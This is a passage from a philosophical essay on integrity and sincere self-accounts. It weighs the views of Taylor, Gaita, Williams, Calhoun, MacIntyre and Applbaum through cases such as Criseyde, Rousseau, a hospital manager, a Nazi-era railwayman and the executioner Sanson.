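Gaita finds this baffling. He thinks Criseyde had no integrity to lose, because turning to Diomede so soon showed that she had never been faithful. He also thinks she doesn't need to suppress any memories. She "need only be stupid", like a woman who tearfully vows to stay with a fifth husband until death and invites the previous four to the wedding. The bride lacks seriousness, though she remembers her earlier vows and isn't hiding a contradiction from herself. Gaita blames a lazy self-indulgence that lets her enjoy making a vow without taking in what a vow is.

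Chaucer's lines fit neither Taylor's reading nor Gaita's very well. Just before vowing to be true to Diomede, Criseyde says that she has been false to one of the noblest men who ever lived and that her reputation for faithfulness in love is gone forever. This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's claim that she slurs over her infidelity. Gaita says that she turned to Diomede after ten days or so, but Chaucer's narrator says that no author records how long it took. The narrator also pities her because she was so sorry. Gaita could reply that people who are not serious often weep, but someone who knows so clearly that she has failed by her own standards seems closest to Taylor's weak-willed person.

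The fifth-time bride is therefore a better example for Gaita than Criseyde is. Taylor would presumably call the bride shallowly sincere, so the two philosophers would reach the same verdict on her. But Taylor would expect her to be ignoring some relevant evidence, while Gaita would not be reassured even if the bride cheerfully admitted all of it.

### Truthfulness without a unified self

Gaita's more important objection is that people can have integrity when their lives lack unity. One of his examples is the mentally ill man who keeps starting again to recover his past. Another is a child of two cultures whose conflict gives him both his strengths and his weaknesses, and at times leaves him rootless and indecisive. His friends are sorry for his pain but can't wish it away, because without it he would be someone else. He too faces his life truthfully, and Gaita thinks he has integrity.

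A third man lives by a code of honour under which he is disgraced for ever if his son murders the king. When his son does so, the murder spoils even the man's happy memories. His wedding, for example, becomes the day an innocent girl married the future father of a murderer. He has lost the unity of his life through no fault of his own, but Gaita thinks he can still, in a sense, keep himself intact by facing his dishonour with proper seriousness.

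These cases make Taylor's idea of an intact self even harder to apply. She concedes early in her paper that this inner condition is unlikely to provide "sufficiently accessible grounds" for saying that someone has integrity. We assume that people who keep promises and stick to their principles under pressure have an intact self, but Casaubon, whose tradesmen are satisfied, shows that this assumption can be wrong. So on Taylor's view, bad conduct can usually show that someone lacks integrity, but neither good conduct nor a sincere avowal can prove that someone has it.

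Gaita avoids this difficulty because he takes "he has kept his inmost self intact" to be a description of how the mentally ill man bears his affliction, not a hypothesis about something hidden. Part of how he bears it is that he resists clichés and comforting fantasies when he tries to understand his past. Other people can see this if they spend enough time with him.

It may still be hard to recognize. Gaita says that the man has an uncompromising spirit of truthfulness, but Pianalto (2012) points out in *Integrity and Struggle* that Gaita does not directly explain what that means. It must be more than sincerity, since Casaubon is sincere. The example suggests that truthful people keep looking for the truth about themselves when it is painful and when they have already lost it several times. If so, an observer would learn more from how someone reacts to an unwelcome fact than from how earnestly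 they speak.

### Standing behind one's words

Gaita also says that we find the mentally ill man "behind his words". To explain this, he distinguishes two senses in which someone could lose the capacity for speech in an accident. One man is left mute, and neurophysiology might explain why. Another still produces sentences, but they are so confused and fragmentary that nobody can really talk to him. People might say that they can never locate him in his words.

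Gaita thinks that if people stand behind their words, others can challenge them about those words. A friend can say "surely you can't think that" and expect the speaker to stop and consider. Gaita regards this as part of what it is to say anything, not as a refinement that only sophisticated speakers achieve.

When the hospital manager tells her staff that honesty comes first, she makes a claim they can challenge her on. If she answers every later challenge by repeating the claim, she may be sincere each time, but she is not standing behind what she said.

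In 1981, Gaita used the idea to argue that a machine could not talk to us as one person talks to another. He thought it made no sense to call on a machine not to be so stupid, or to ask it why it always thinks in clichés. People now say such things to language models all the time, and the models respond, often by revising their answers. To defend his claim, Gaita would therefore have to show that even a good reply from a machine would have nobody behind it who could answer for it, and he largely takes this for granted.

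### Inner conflict and self-control

According to Taylor, people of integrity are not tempted to betray their commitments. She thinks being tempted means seeing a reason to do the wrong thing and weighing it, and that truly committed people don't consider such reasons. Gaita replies with the example of a man who comes home from three months' climbing in the Himalayas and finds a friend's wife in his bed. He is tempted, but he has nothing to weigh, because he sees that her beauty is not even a bad reason for committing adultery.

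Pianalto suggests that Taylor is talking about considering an act and Gaita about feeling its pull. This leads to a distinction between two kinds of integrity. People have psychological integrity to the extent that their desires, beliefs and actions are in harmony. They have practical integrity if they stay true to their commitments in what they do and in how they deliberate, even when they feel deeply conflicted.

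The difference matters most for people whose conflicts never go away. Suppose two sober alcoholics have equally strong cravings. The first has to argue herself out of drinking each time. The second recognizes the craving, gives it no weight as a reason, and goes for a jog or to a meeting of Alcoholics Anonymous. Neither has full psychological integrity. Pianalto thinks the second has more practical integrity than the first, and that the strength of her cravings does not reduce it. The cravings do limit what else she can commit herself to. For example, she may have to give up her ambition of becoming a world-class bartender.

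Cottingham would still see her as divided. He thinks people who control a disreputable impulse through effort deserve credit, but that their self-control shows they have not integrated the darker side of their character. He values harmony mainly because it makes a life more stable. Someone with unresolved tensions may live well for years, but the tensions can erupt in a crisis. This is a fair reason to prefer harmony where people can achieve it, but a weak reason to deny integrity to the woman who goes for a jog, since she may have done everything anyone could about her cravings and has shown that she can live with them.

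Other conflicts are between things a person values, and here harmony may not be desirable. The philosopher Maria Lugones wrote about being both a lesbian and a member of a Latina culture whose norms are heterosexist. She did not know whether she could ever unify these identities, or whether she should want to. Calhoun concluded from Lugones's case that integrity may sometimes require people to resist the impulse to resolve their inconsistencies. Pianalto agrees, and adds that a person who favours one such identity on a particular occasion does not reject the other by doing so. We should judge her by the pattern of her choices and by how well she understands them.

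Pianalto does not extend this tolerance to people who hide a conflict from themselves. Repression, denial and self-deception count against practical integrity as much as against psychological integrity. So does a calm that someone achieves by becoming insensitive to other people's claims.

### The case against wholeheartedness

Golden, in *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, argues that inner harmony is the wrong ideal, and takes Frankfurt's wholeheartedness as the chief example. Frankfurt says that wholehearted people are as free as human beings can reasonably hope to be, because nothing in them opposes what they are doing. Golden replies that a kidnapped man may come to identify so fully with his captors that he hates the thought of leaving them, and that such a man is hardly free even though he has no inner conflict.

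Golden also points out that fanatics are as resolute as anyone. If integrity consisted in holding firmly to the demands of one's commitments as one already understands them, we could not adequately distinguish a fanatic from a person of integrity. In Golden's view, the trouble is that people become attached to their own way of caring about something and confuse it with the thing itself. Someone devoted to a friend can be wrong about what the friend needs. Golden instead proposes humility, which means taking the friend more seriously than one's current idea of friendship and welcoming criticism that might change that idea.

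Frankfurt could answer that people can wholeheartedly want others to correct them. He accepts that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable, but denies that it is ever desirable for its own sake. Golden objects that if inner peace is the goal, people have a reason to avoid whatever disturbs it, including justified criticism. Casaubon is a good example of this real danger. But it follows only that harmony is not enough for integrity, and a person could still be better off with harmony than without it.

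Humility can also be misused, because shallowly sincere people could describe every broken promise as growth. Golden says that humble people are willing to take up their commitments differently but do not look for chances to abandon them. To tell the humble from the shallowly sincere, we need something like Taylor's rule that people who change a commitment must see a reason for changing it. It also helps to ask who benefits. A man who decides that friendship never required him to repay loans has probably not learned anything, while one who listens to his friend's complaints and becomes a better friend probably has.

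### Which inconsistencies count

Even Taylor thinks many inconsistencies are harmless. Leonora, the heroine of Beethoven's opera, systematically deceives people who treat her as a friend, because she is trying to free her husband from prison. Taylor thinks she keeps her integrity because she has a sufficient reason. Besides believing that her reason is sufficient, Leonora must have got her values right in light of the evidence, without deceiving herself about it.

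Taylor also disagrees with Bernard Williams about Jim, a traveller who comes upon a captain about to have twenty innocent villagers shot. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim were committed only to avoiding killing anyone himself, he could ask a friend to do the shooting, which would be disgraceful. His commitment must be to something like the sanctity of life, and he will violate that whatever he does. Taylor therefore sees no reason to think that Jim would lose his integrity by shooting. George, the chemist offered a job in weapons research, is in a different position. His opposition to biological warfare rests on wider views about how to treat people, which also shape how he brings up his children. If he took the job, he would have to stop expressing those views in part of his life or bend them to fit his work, and Taylor doubts that he could do either without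 deceiving himself.

For Taylor, then, inconsistency counts against integrity when it divides a person's identity, which usually involves ignoring evidence. Gaita would find a lack of integrity in someone who keeps starting life over and disclaims the past each time, even if each new life were perfectly consistent, because he doesn't think contradiction is the fault. On Pianalto's practical conception, a conflict counts when it affects what people do or seriously consider doing, or when they conceal it from themselves. Golden worries more about people who refuse to consider changing than about people who change.

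These differences matter less to an onlooker than they might seem to. Suppose the hospital manager dreads giving patients bad news but always gives it. Cottingham would call her divided, while Gaita and Pianalto would probably find nothing lacking, but her patients hear the truth either way. If she has instead kept quiet for years, never reads the complaints and still calls herself an honest manager, all these philosophers would find her integrity lacking, even if she meant it.

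## The view that an account counts once others can test it

Gaita thought that when people stand behind their words, others can challenge them and expect them to think again. Some philosophers give this kind of exchange much more importance. They doubt that a sincere self-account proves integrity, but think it matters because it gives others something to hold the agent to. Bernard Williams explains how other people's reliance can turn passing states of mind into beliefs and commitments. Cheshire Calhoun argues that integrity itself is partly a way of treating other people.

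### Rousseau's faith in sincerity

*Truth and truthfulness* (Williams, 2002) contrasts Rousseau's idea of what it takes to be a truthful person with Diderot's.

Rousseau admitted that his *Confessions* must contain mistakes about dates and events, but insisted that he could not be deceived about what he had felt or what his feelings had made him do. He also thought sincerity could secure the other virtues. People who speak frankly presumably have no reason to hide their motives, so their motives must be ones others can share or at least accept without fear.

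An episode in the *Confessions* shows the problem with this. Rousseau stole a ribbon and, when suspected, accused a fellow servant who had been a good friend to him. She lost her job and left without a reference. He felt remorse for the rest of his life, but he pleads that he acted from embarrassment, not malice, and that he thought of her name only because he had meant to give her the ribbon. Williams sees self-deception in Rousseau's hint that this motive was somehow kind.

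Rousseau treats his worst acts as episodes of weakness that do not belong to his real self, which he thinks is good. Williams replies that this can't reassure anyone, because a person with this kind of weakness is no more reliable than a malicious one. The next servant to work beside Rousseau would want to know whether he would blame her when he was embarrassed again, and hearing about his good heart would not help her find out.

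### Rameau's nephew

In *Rameau's Nephew*, Diderot describes a conversation with a famous composer's nephew, who makes his living by flattering and amusing the rich. The nephew cheerfully admits this, does not deceive himself and hides very little, so he is at least as candid as Rousseau. But he has no settled character for his candour to reveal, so what he declares at noon is a poor guide to what he will declare in the evening. On Williams's reading, even his flattery does not steadily misreport his opinions, because he briefly but really becomes what his audience wants.

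The nephew is an extreme case, but Williams thinks Diderot meant him to illustrate something about everyone. Diderot compared the self to a swarm of bees and to a harp that the wind plays. Most people are much steadier than the nephew, and the question is how they become so.

People who ask whether the hospital manager's speech about honesty matched her commitment assume that she already had one. If Diderot is right, she may have had only a warm feeling about honesty, which could have become a commitment or faded within a few days.

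### How other people steady a mind

Some beliefs stay steady with little help. A person who remembers where she parked her car does not usually change her mind about it when her mood changes. Opinions about other people, views about what is worthwhile and interpretations of one's own past are less steady. Williams says that if they change too often for purely internal reasons, they are something like moods rather than beliefs.

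Williams thinks people's views become steadier because others need to rely on them. Suppose a new doctor asks the manager whether patients should hear bad news at once. She has several half-formed inclinations, some of them cowardly. But the doctor will act on her answer, so she has to consider whether she can let him rely on it, and deciding what to tell him may settle what she thinks. Once she has told him, she has some reason to keep that view, and the doctor may remind her of it if she doesn't. According to Williams, people do not calculate any of this, but learn to have fairly steady views as they grow up among others who share these needs.

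He gives a similar account of desires. When people think about what to do, attractive possibilities come to mind before they have accepted them as true or adopted them as aims. Such a possibility may become a belief or a desire, and it can easily become the wrong one. The manager might begin by liking the idea of a hospital where patients are told everything. She could make this one of her aims with some effort, but she could also slip without any effort into believing that she already runs such a hospital.

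Other people can help prevent this, mainly because their wishes differ from hers. Martin, in *Williams and Cusk on Technologies of the Self*, illustrates this with the artist Sophie Calle, who received an email ending a relationship and asked more than a hundred women to interpret it. Martin imagines Calle beginning with an idle wish to be somebody else. The women's responses could turn that wish into a serious plan to break with her past, or strengthen her commitment to the life she had.

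### When saying it helps to make it true

Williams concludes that sincerely professing something can help make it true. A person who feels drawn to a group's values declares them, and the others take him at his word and treat him accordingly. In time, Williams writes, "I become what with increasing steadiness I can sincerely profess." This process takes much longer than the few minutes in which Velleman's robot could make "I'm heading for the library" true by itself, and, at least in the social case, it needs other people.

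People also cannot become whatever they like by declaring it. Williams uses "acknowledgement" for something that is neither simply a discovery nor simply a decision. In the 1930s, many assimilated Jews who had always known they were Jewish came to acknowledge it as their identity, because going on as though it made no difference would now have been evasion. They felt constrained by something outside their will. Williams thinks this sense of constraint, along with a readiness to resist fantasy, separates acknowledgement from make-believe.

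The risk of wishful thinking is still high. A man who says he posted a letter is either right or wrong when he says it, but if he says he is now a committed pacifist, his statement may be only partly true so far, and he can easily mistake his hope for fact. Williams warns that people may fail to notice the need to be truthful with themselves just when that need is greatest.

His example is Julie, the heroine of Rousseau's novel *La nouvelle Héloïse*, who gives up her lover, Saint-Preux, and marries another man. She says that the wedding service has given her back to herself, and she is as sincere as she can be. Yet her last letters allow the reading that she was always, at heart, the woman who loved Saint-Preux.

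Williams thinks such declarations can fail, because they include a kind of prediction that the person will be able to live under this description of themselves without fantasy. Unhappiness alone doesn't refute the prediction, since an authentic life can go badly through bad luck. But if the manager says she has become someone who tells patients the truth, and every month she has to explain away another time she kept silent, her prediction is failing, and her staff can see this as well as she can, probably sooner.

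### Calhoun's social virtue

Williams's argument shows that people need one another to have steady commitments. It doesn't show that they owe one another an account of those commitments, and he says that no reasoning of this kind could compel a selfish man to cooperate. Calhoun's theory of integrity comes closer to establishing such a duty.

Calhoun begins by criticizing the integrated-self view, the identity view, and what she calls the "clean hands" view of integrity. The last holds that people of integrity keep their own agency pure, especially when others press them to take part in something evil. Calhoun objects that each view replaces integrity with something else, such as having a unified will or remaining the same self. We also expect integrity in matters that are not central to a person's identity. A critic who praises a bad novel to please an influential friend shows a lack of integrity,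 even if reviewing is only a hobby.

Calhoun also objects that all three pictures make integrity a private matter. A critic who cared only about her relation to herself could write an honest review in her diary and publish the flattering one. Calhoun would say that this critic has let down her readers, who are also trying to work out which books are worth their time. She thinks people of integrity treat their own judgments as ones that "matter, or ought to matter, to fellow deliberators". Lying about those judgments, or recanting them under pressure, usually shows that a person does not treat them this way.

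In *Moral Aims*, a review of Calhoun's collected essays, Norlock stresses that integrity as Calhoun describes it requires people to stand behind their convictions while taking other people's doubts about them seriously. If Calhoun is right, explaining oneself to someone with a reasonable doubt is part of acting with integrity, as well as evidence of it.

Norlock has some doubts about Calhoun's claim that people must offer their *best* judgment. She thinks someone can have integrity while being very unsure that their judgment is their best, provided they are willing to face scrutiny and to be wrong. This seems right. A manager who says, "I'm not certain this is the right rule, but it's the one I follow, and here is why," has still given her staff a rule and reasons to hold her to.

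### Answering a charge of inconsistency

Greg Scherkoske has developed Calhoun's idea. According to *Integrity and the Virtues of Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people of integrity are committed to holding only convictions they can defend. When they assert, advise or promise something, they give others an assurance and take responsibility for the reasons behind it. An agent who answers a charge of inconsistency gives this kind of assurance.

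A good answer gives a reason that binds the agent in future. The Vicar of Bray is traditionally said to have changed his religion to suit each new monarch. When someone called him a turncoat, he replied that he had always kept his principle, which was "to live and die the Vicar of Bray". This reply is candid, fits everything he did and lets others predict what he will do next, but it commits him to nothing that his parishioners could rely on when he tells them what to believe.

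The manager's rule about reliable and provisional results works better because it also covers cases that haven't arisen yet. Because she has stated the rule, her staff can tell when she breaks it.

Suppose others test the manager's account by bringing up the encouraging results that she passed on early. She could reply that those cases were different. That may be fair if she is willing to apply the same distinction next time, but she can't keep inventing new distinctions, any more than George could keep reordering his principles. If the cases were not different, she should admit that what she did doesn't fit what she said. An admission can be sincere and still fall short, as Rousseau's did when he confessed to the theft and the lie but explained that they were not really like him. The manager's admission would be worth more if she asked a nurse to check each evening that she had telephoned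 every patient whose result was confirmed.

She must also be open to correction, though she needn't yield to every critic. Scherkoske points out that people tend to keep their beliefs and plans without reexamining them, and that disagreement from someone equally well placed to judge puts them under rational pressure to reconsider. People of integrity reconsider when the challenge warrants it and defer selectively to others' expertise. The manager should probably listen to a radiologist about when a scan is reliable, but she can ignore a finance director who only wants fewer complaints.

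The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Calhoun's "proper respect" because it is often hard to say how much weight a critic deserves. Hugh Breakey's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, may help a little. He thinks integrity includes specific commitments, such as trustworthiness and not coercing others, that make strong-minded people safe to deliberate with. A manager who threatens to dismiss the nurse who raised the matter has broken the commitment not to coerce others, whether or not the nurse's objection was sound.

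Scherkoske classes integrity as an epistemic virtue, one that helps people reach correct views. The reviewer objects that it must also be practical, since people give assurances about what they will do. The objection is good, because a manager could win every argument for disclosure without ever disclosing anything. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman draws a related distinction in politics between expressive sincerity and discursive integrity. He argues that although sincerity is valuable, we should not neglect discursive integrity when we try to improve political debate.

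### Audiences that share the mistake

An agent can answer other people's questions well and still be badly wrong if those people make the same mistake. J's colleagues on the railway shared his standards and would hardly have challenged his answer. Williams warns that in helping a friend decide something, I may reinforce the friend's fantasy, and that together we may project our wishes into a "deceptive social hologram". Swindlers also rely on one another, so the process that steadies good commitments can steady bad ones too.

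The best reply uses Williams's own explanation that other people help because their wishes differ from ours. Agreement from people who want the account to be true is therefore worth little. If the manager's deputies also dread difficult conversations, the patient who waited a week for news is a better judge of her explanation than they are. In general, the most useful questioners are likely to be people who bear the consequences of the conduct, such as J's passengers, to whom he never had to explain himself.

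Calhoun's work on "abnormal moral contexts" suggests another reply. In these contexts, people do not share an understanding of which acts are wrong, so someone may do wrong without being blameworthy. According to Norlock, Calhoun thinks it can still be reasonable to reproach such a person. Outsiders who do so raise a question that nobody in the person's own community would have asked, and they can learn something from whether the person considers it or only repeats the local rule.

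However, any audience can be wrong, and Weithman would say that a person who satisfied every critic would still not display integrity if the judgment they stood by was false. This is probably too strict. According to the encyclopedia, people can strongly reject the Pope's views on the role of women in the Church and still regard him as a man of integrity. But Weithman is right that scrutiny has limits. When an account survives hard questions from people with different interests, we have good reason to think it is not a private fantasy, but less reason to think its principles are sound.

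### People who cannot get a fair hearing

Other agents give good answers, but nobody listens. As a child, Rousseau truthfully denied breaking a comb, and the adults did not believe him. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, analyses cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. If Williams is right about how minds become steady, the harm goes beyond insult, because such prejudice deprives people of listeners who rely on what they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* also warns that such prejudice can seriously damage a person's self-development.

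Calhoun has written about "moral revolutionaries", whose moral understanding is better than their society's. Their peers may reject or abandon them, and some compromise to get by. Weithman uses this kind of case to raise a puzzle for Calhoun's theory. A woman might live in a village that thinks women's opinions about marriage don't matter. She agrees that hers will never matter there, and writes for readers in the city. If integrity requires her to act as if her judgment matters to the village, she can do so only by going against her own judgment about who her audience is.

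Calhoun can answer that the woman's judgment *ought* to matter to the village, whether or not it does, and that the woman does not deny this by writing for the city. Calhoun also allows for exceptions, saying that concealing one's views shows a lack of integrity "absent a special sort of story". A dissident who lies to the secret police has such a story. Williams makes a similar allowance for Julie. Even if she could not tell anyone what she would say with most conviction, we can still ask what she would say if she could. On this reading, people are answerable if they are ready to answer a fair questioner, even if they never meet one.

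But anyone can claim to be waiting for a fair questioner. Rousseau thought he had made himself perfectly plain, so he concluded that people who misunderstood him must be malicious. In his last years he believed they had formed a conspiracy, and he treated each new misunderstanding as further proof. A person who really has been denied a fair hearing can usually describe an objection they would accept as fair, which Rousseau by then could not do. The dissident might say that her old friends are entitled to an answer but the police are not, and then listen when one of those friends tells her she has been reckless with other people's safety.

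Outsiders should also be careful about what they infer from silence. If the manager's staff have asked her about the patient three times and she has changed the subject each time, they have learned something about her. But the woman's silence about her reasons is not evidence against her if nobody in the village has ever asked for them.

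## Whether integrity allows different conduct in different roles

The hospital manager's staff can question her only about what they see at work, and she may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose her brother had a persistent cough, and she told him before he had a scan that she feared cancer. She would never say that to a patient. An observer who knew how she spoke to both might conclude that she has one standard of honesty for her family and another for everyone else. She would probably reply that she applies a single standard in two roles.

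### What "consistent across roles" can mean

The manager and her critic could both be right, because people can be consistent across roles in at least three ways.

- They can perform the same acts in every role. The manager does not, since she shares unconfirmed fears with her brother and keeps them from patients.
- They can apply the same principles to different duties. The manager may think that people should hear whatever they can sensibly rely on. Her brother knows that she is guessing, but a patient might take a guess from a hospital manager as a medical finding.
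- They can be equally ready to question each role. The manager would then ask whether the hospital's rules deserve her obedience, just as she might ask whether her family's habits do, and she would sometimes refuse to go along with them.

Integrity can't require people to act the same way in every role. A father who cheers for his daughter's team should stop if he agrees to referee the match, and nobody would think less of him for it. The serious disagreement is over whether it is enough for people to keep the same principles across their roles, or whether integrity also requires them to question the roles themselves.

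Even principles shared across roles can be hard to recognize from outside. Covaleskie (2011), in *Integrity and Identity*, discusses two groups whose conduct changes at work. The sociologist Robert Jackall described corporate executives who follow a kind of warrior code at the office that directly opposes the morality they live by at home, so that what makes them proud in one place would shame them in the other. Covaleskie calls them "bi-moral" and thinks they lack integrity. Philip Jackson and his colleagues interviewed the second group, schoolteachers who behaved better in class than they usually would because they knew they were role models. Jackson's team called this "upward hypocrisy", but Covaleskie thinks the teachers may be living up to their own idea of how they should be, and that with practice the good behaviour may become a habit.

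The teachers may have one standard that they meet better at work, while the executives have two. We can tell which is true of someone by how they react to their own worse conduct. A teacher who is ashamed of snapping at her children is holding herself to her classroom standard at home. If she sees nothing wrong with it, then patience was only a job requirement for her and never a moral ideal, as Covaleskie says of such teachers.

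### MacIntyre's argument against compartmentalization

MacIntyre thinks people of integrity must be able to question their roles, and he argues for this by asking what people are responsible for. In his view, they are responsible for what they do intentionally. They may also be responsible for incidental features of their acts that they should have noticed, and for at least some effects they could have predicted.

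A role sometimes excuses people from considering some consequences of their actions. An examiner who gives a prize to the candidate with the highest marks may know that this candidate is the most arrogant and that winning will make him worse. It is the examiner's job to ignore this. But suppose a clerk in a lost property office returns a handgun to its owner, as the job requires, knowing that the owner is dangerously paranoid. The clerk is responsible for the danger, and might be responsible even if he didn't know about the owner's paranoia but should have found out. The rules of the two jobs don't explain why the examiner has an excuse and the clerk does not, so each must be able to tell, without relying on those rules, whether their role excuses them.

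MacIntyre thinks people can do this only if they see themselves as more than the sum of their roles. They also need good reason to trust their own judgment when it goes against what nearly everyone expects of them, which they get by letting co-workers, family and friends criticize their reasoning. Finally, they have to regard themselves as answerable to others as human beings, not just as examiners or clerks.

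In MacIntyre's view, this independence requires both integrity and constancy. People with integrity, in his sense, have educated themselves until they can no longer be one kind of person in one setting and quite another elsewhere. Someone with both virtues can still be a good clerk or treasurer, but there are things no job could get them to do.

People in a compartmentalized society lack this independence. The norms of each area of life determine what counts as a relevant consideration there, and people have no setting in which to examine those norms with others and act on their conclusions. MacIntyre uses this to explain why the power company executives gave different answers in different roles. He thinks that if one of them had gone to a policy meeting and proposed reducing overall power consumption, the others might have treated it as a joke or ignored it, and if he had persisted, they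 would have stopped treating him as a participant.

MacIntyre's fullest example is about lying. In it, a company's chief executive exaggerates the progress of a research project to keep customers and support the share price. The company's scientists must not lie to him or contradict him in public. If the same scientists falsify data in a journal article, their colleagues will expel them from the profession. At a party, they can lie freely to seem interesting or escape a bore. MacIntyre says people often move between these standards without being conscious of it.

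The party lies are a weak example of a divided self, since a single principle could allow them. Someone might think that lying is wrong only when people rely on what they hear, and few people rely on party talk. By the same principle, the scientists' silence would be wrong, because customers and investors do rely on the company's reports. A scientist who thinks about it will see that the silence, unlike the party lies, threatens her integrity.

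The evidence from the executives is also fairly thin, since MacIntyre gives no figures. Some of them may have had good reason to answer differently, because they had obligations to their companies that they did not have as citizens. The case is worrying because they seemed unaware of the difference. If they had been applying one principle to different duties, they should at least have been able to notice that their answers differed and explain why.

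MacIntyre thinks compartmentalized people feel no conflict between their roles because they never compare them. By contrast, Lynne McFall imagines that she is a ship's captain who sees her husband drowning on one side of the ship and two other passengers on the other. As captain she should save the two, and as a wife she should save her husband. In Covaleskie's reading, whichever she does, she will be ashamed of it in her other role. She can feel this only because she brings both roles to the same decision. So a person who reports that their roles never conflict may have been lucky, or may have stopped comparing them.

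### How the divided self helps to divide itself

MacIntyre argues that even if society divides people in this way, they are partly to blame because they help to do it. Moving smoothly from one role to another takes skill, which people now admire as adaptability, and this skill belongs to the person rather than to any of the roles.

Roles also leave people with choices. A ticket-seller can be cheerful or sullen, careless or conscientious, and in choosing he assumes some view of how best to do the job. This raises further questions, such as what standard he should judge by and whether he should go on doing the job in this way. MacIntyre thinks that anyone who always stops thinking before reaching these questions needs "a peculiar kind of self-discipline". People need a similar discipline to keep overlooking their own contradictions. Others can give them a motive to develop it, but they can't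 develop it without their active co-operation. He concludes that the apparent gaps in the divided self are refusals, and that divided people are co-authors of their condition.

This argument works against the idea that people are simply the products of their roles, but it doesn't show how much blame they deserve. New employees may pick up a habit of not asking certain questions as they pick up office slang, without ever deciding to. MacIntyre can accept this, since he says responsibility is shared, and some people's share may be small. The argument is strongest when we can point to a question that someone began to ask and then dropped.

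### Why J's defence fails

J, the railwayman whose trains took people to extermination camps, had begun to ask such a question but dropped it when his superiors told him to take no interest in what his trains carried.

MacIntyre accepts that J did not know, but argues that J was responsible for his own ignorance. He thinks people who insist that men like J must have known are making the wrong accusation, because it implies that J would be innocent if he had not known.

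By the standards of his job, J was right to say that he had done his duty. But his questioners wanted to know why he thought his job's responsibilities were the only ones he had, and he could not answer by appealing to those same standards. His defence would fail even if every factual statement in it were correct, so showing that he was sincere would not help.

MacIntyre also thinks J is more responsible than people in compartmentalized societies. They are typically unaware of how they live, but J could say, proudly and defiantly, that keeping to one's assigned roles was the best way to live. He had therefore made a judgment about his roles as a whole, and he was responsible for never examining it.

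J's best reply is that he could not have examined his judgment. MacIntyre concedes that J "perhaps could not" have opened it to extended scrutiny. Everyone around J took the same standards for granted, and MacIntyre himself says that people need a place where they can question such standards together. It therefore seems harsh to blame J for not questioning them alone.

J's early curiosity partly answers this. It shows that he could ask what his trains carried and that he understood the instruction to stop. MacIntyre proposes as a moral maxim that people should always ask what their society needs them not to know. J didn't need a philosopher or critical friends to think of that question, because his superiors had told him explicitly what he was not to find out. Still, mild curiosity about pig-iron and cattle falls short of moral doubt, and MacIntyre thinks a whole social order shared J's guilt.

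### The case for the executioner of Paris

The idea that people should act differently in different roles has much better defenders than J, who is an easy target for critics because few people would now say that he should have gone on scheduling those trains. They can point out that a criminal trial needs a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each care about one side of the case. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) explains this as a division of moral labour. Each professional ignores reasons that belong to somebody else's job, and sets aside personal opinions that would make the outcome depend on who does the work. If the system as a whole takes account of everything that matters, each professional has a principled reason to be one-sided.

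Applbaum (1995), in *Professional Detachment*, tested such arguments on Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. According to The Paris Review's *The Bloody Family History of the Guillotine*, Sanson took over his sick father's work at fifteen and formally inherited the office in 1778. He served Louis XVI and executed him in January 1793. During the Terror that followed, the government ordered him to execute more than two thousand people in a year. Members of successive factions gave him orders and were later brought to him as prisoners. He handed the office to his son in 1795, having presided over nearly three thousand deaths.

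A courtier who served all these governments would look like the Vicar of Bray, who changed his religion to keep his post. Sanson, however, can say that he never changed sides, because he never took one. For almost forty years he pursued the same good, the proper execution of lawful sentences, under governments that otherwise agreed on little. On the face of it, this is what MacIntyre means by constancy.

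Applbaum imagines the executioner Sanson defending himself against a critic called Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the article, *Session 26 Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, summarize the debate. Mercier begins by calling Sanson a hired killer. Sanson answers that doctors, lawyers and soldiers also take money, and that his work, like theirs, has high standards that other practitioners are best able to judge. Mercier wants a reason that would persuade someone who is not an executioner.

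Sanson then appeals to the rule of law. Courts decide who should die, and he carries out their decisions. If he let his own opinion of each sentence interfere, people would live or die according to the executioner's views. He adds that citizens who approve of capital punishment can't consistently despise him for it, because he acts in their name. Mercier replies that the law may require executions, but it does not require any particular person to become an executioner. And if citizens share responsibility for what Sanson does, perhaps they should give up capital punishment, since it turns men into killers.

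Mercier next charges that Sanson has no integrity because he kills for any boss. Sanson denies that he follows orders blindly. He is committed to social order, which he thinks depends on only the state using violence. If the state became so unstable that carrying out its sentences no longer served order, he would resign. Until then, he prevents something worse, because people who trust the executioner will not take revenge themselves. Many angry citizens would have killed Robespierre, the leader of the Terror, but only Sanson could do so as the state's executioner.

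Sanson accepts that this commits him to executing innocent people if an authorized court has condemned them. When Mercier says that he should care more about being a good man than a good executioner, Sanson agrees that nobody should take up a bad profession. He thinks people must judge a role as a whole before they commit to it, and can't go back to judging each act afterward. If he refused to execute people he thought innocent, he would be killing the others because he personally condemned them, which would make him an assassin.

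### Applbaum's replies

This is a much better defence than J's. Sanson gives reasons that outsiders can understand, and he names a condition under which he would stop. He also can't claim that his job hid anything from him. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes contrast him with Adolf Eichmann, whose official language, according to Hannah Arendt, was connected with an inability to think from anyone else's point of view. Sanson watched people die, and he was so notorious that others kept asking him to explain himself.

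Applbaum nevertheless thinks such arguments prove less than professionals suppose. People make the rules of a role, and nothing guarantees that those rules are morally good. He thinks Sanson's case shows that doing a job well can require acting badly. By themselves, Sanson's high standards are therefore evidence only that he was a good executioner.

Sanson also relies on describing his acts in professional terms, as executing people and not merely killing them. Applbaum replies that an act can have several true descriptions and that a new one does not make the old one false. A business that calls a broken promise "nonperformance of a contract" has still broken its promise, and Sanson still killed Robespierre when he executed him.

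The appeal to a division of labour has a different weakness, which is that a society's good reason to allow an institution doesn't necessarily give a person inside it good reason to do everything it allows. Applbaum writes, "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people." He thinks roles ordinarily can't permit conduct that would otherwise be wrong, though he accepts that fairness can sometimes permit such conduct in a role, but only under strict conditions.

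To show how sincere people can miss this, he imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and manipulates everyone else for their own gain. In Roland, each person appoints a trustee to look after their interests, and the trustees cheat and manipulate on behalf of their clients. The same people suffer the same harms in both countries, but the people of Roland spend their days doing their duty to others, often with distaste, and are proud of their virtue. If asked to account for themselves, they would give sincere and even rather moving answers.

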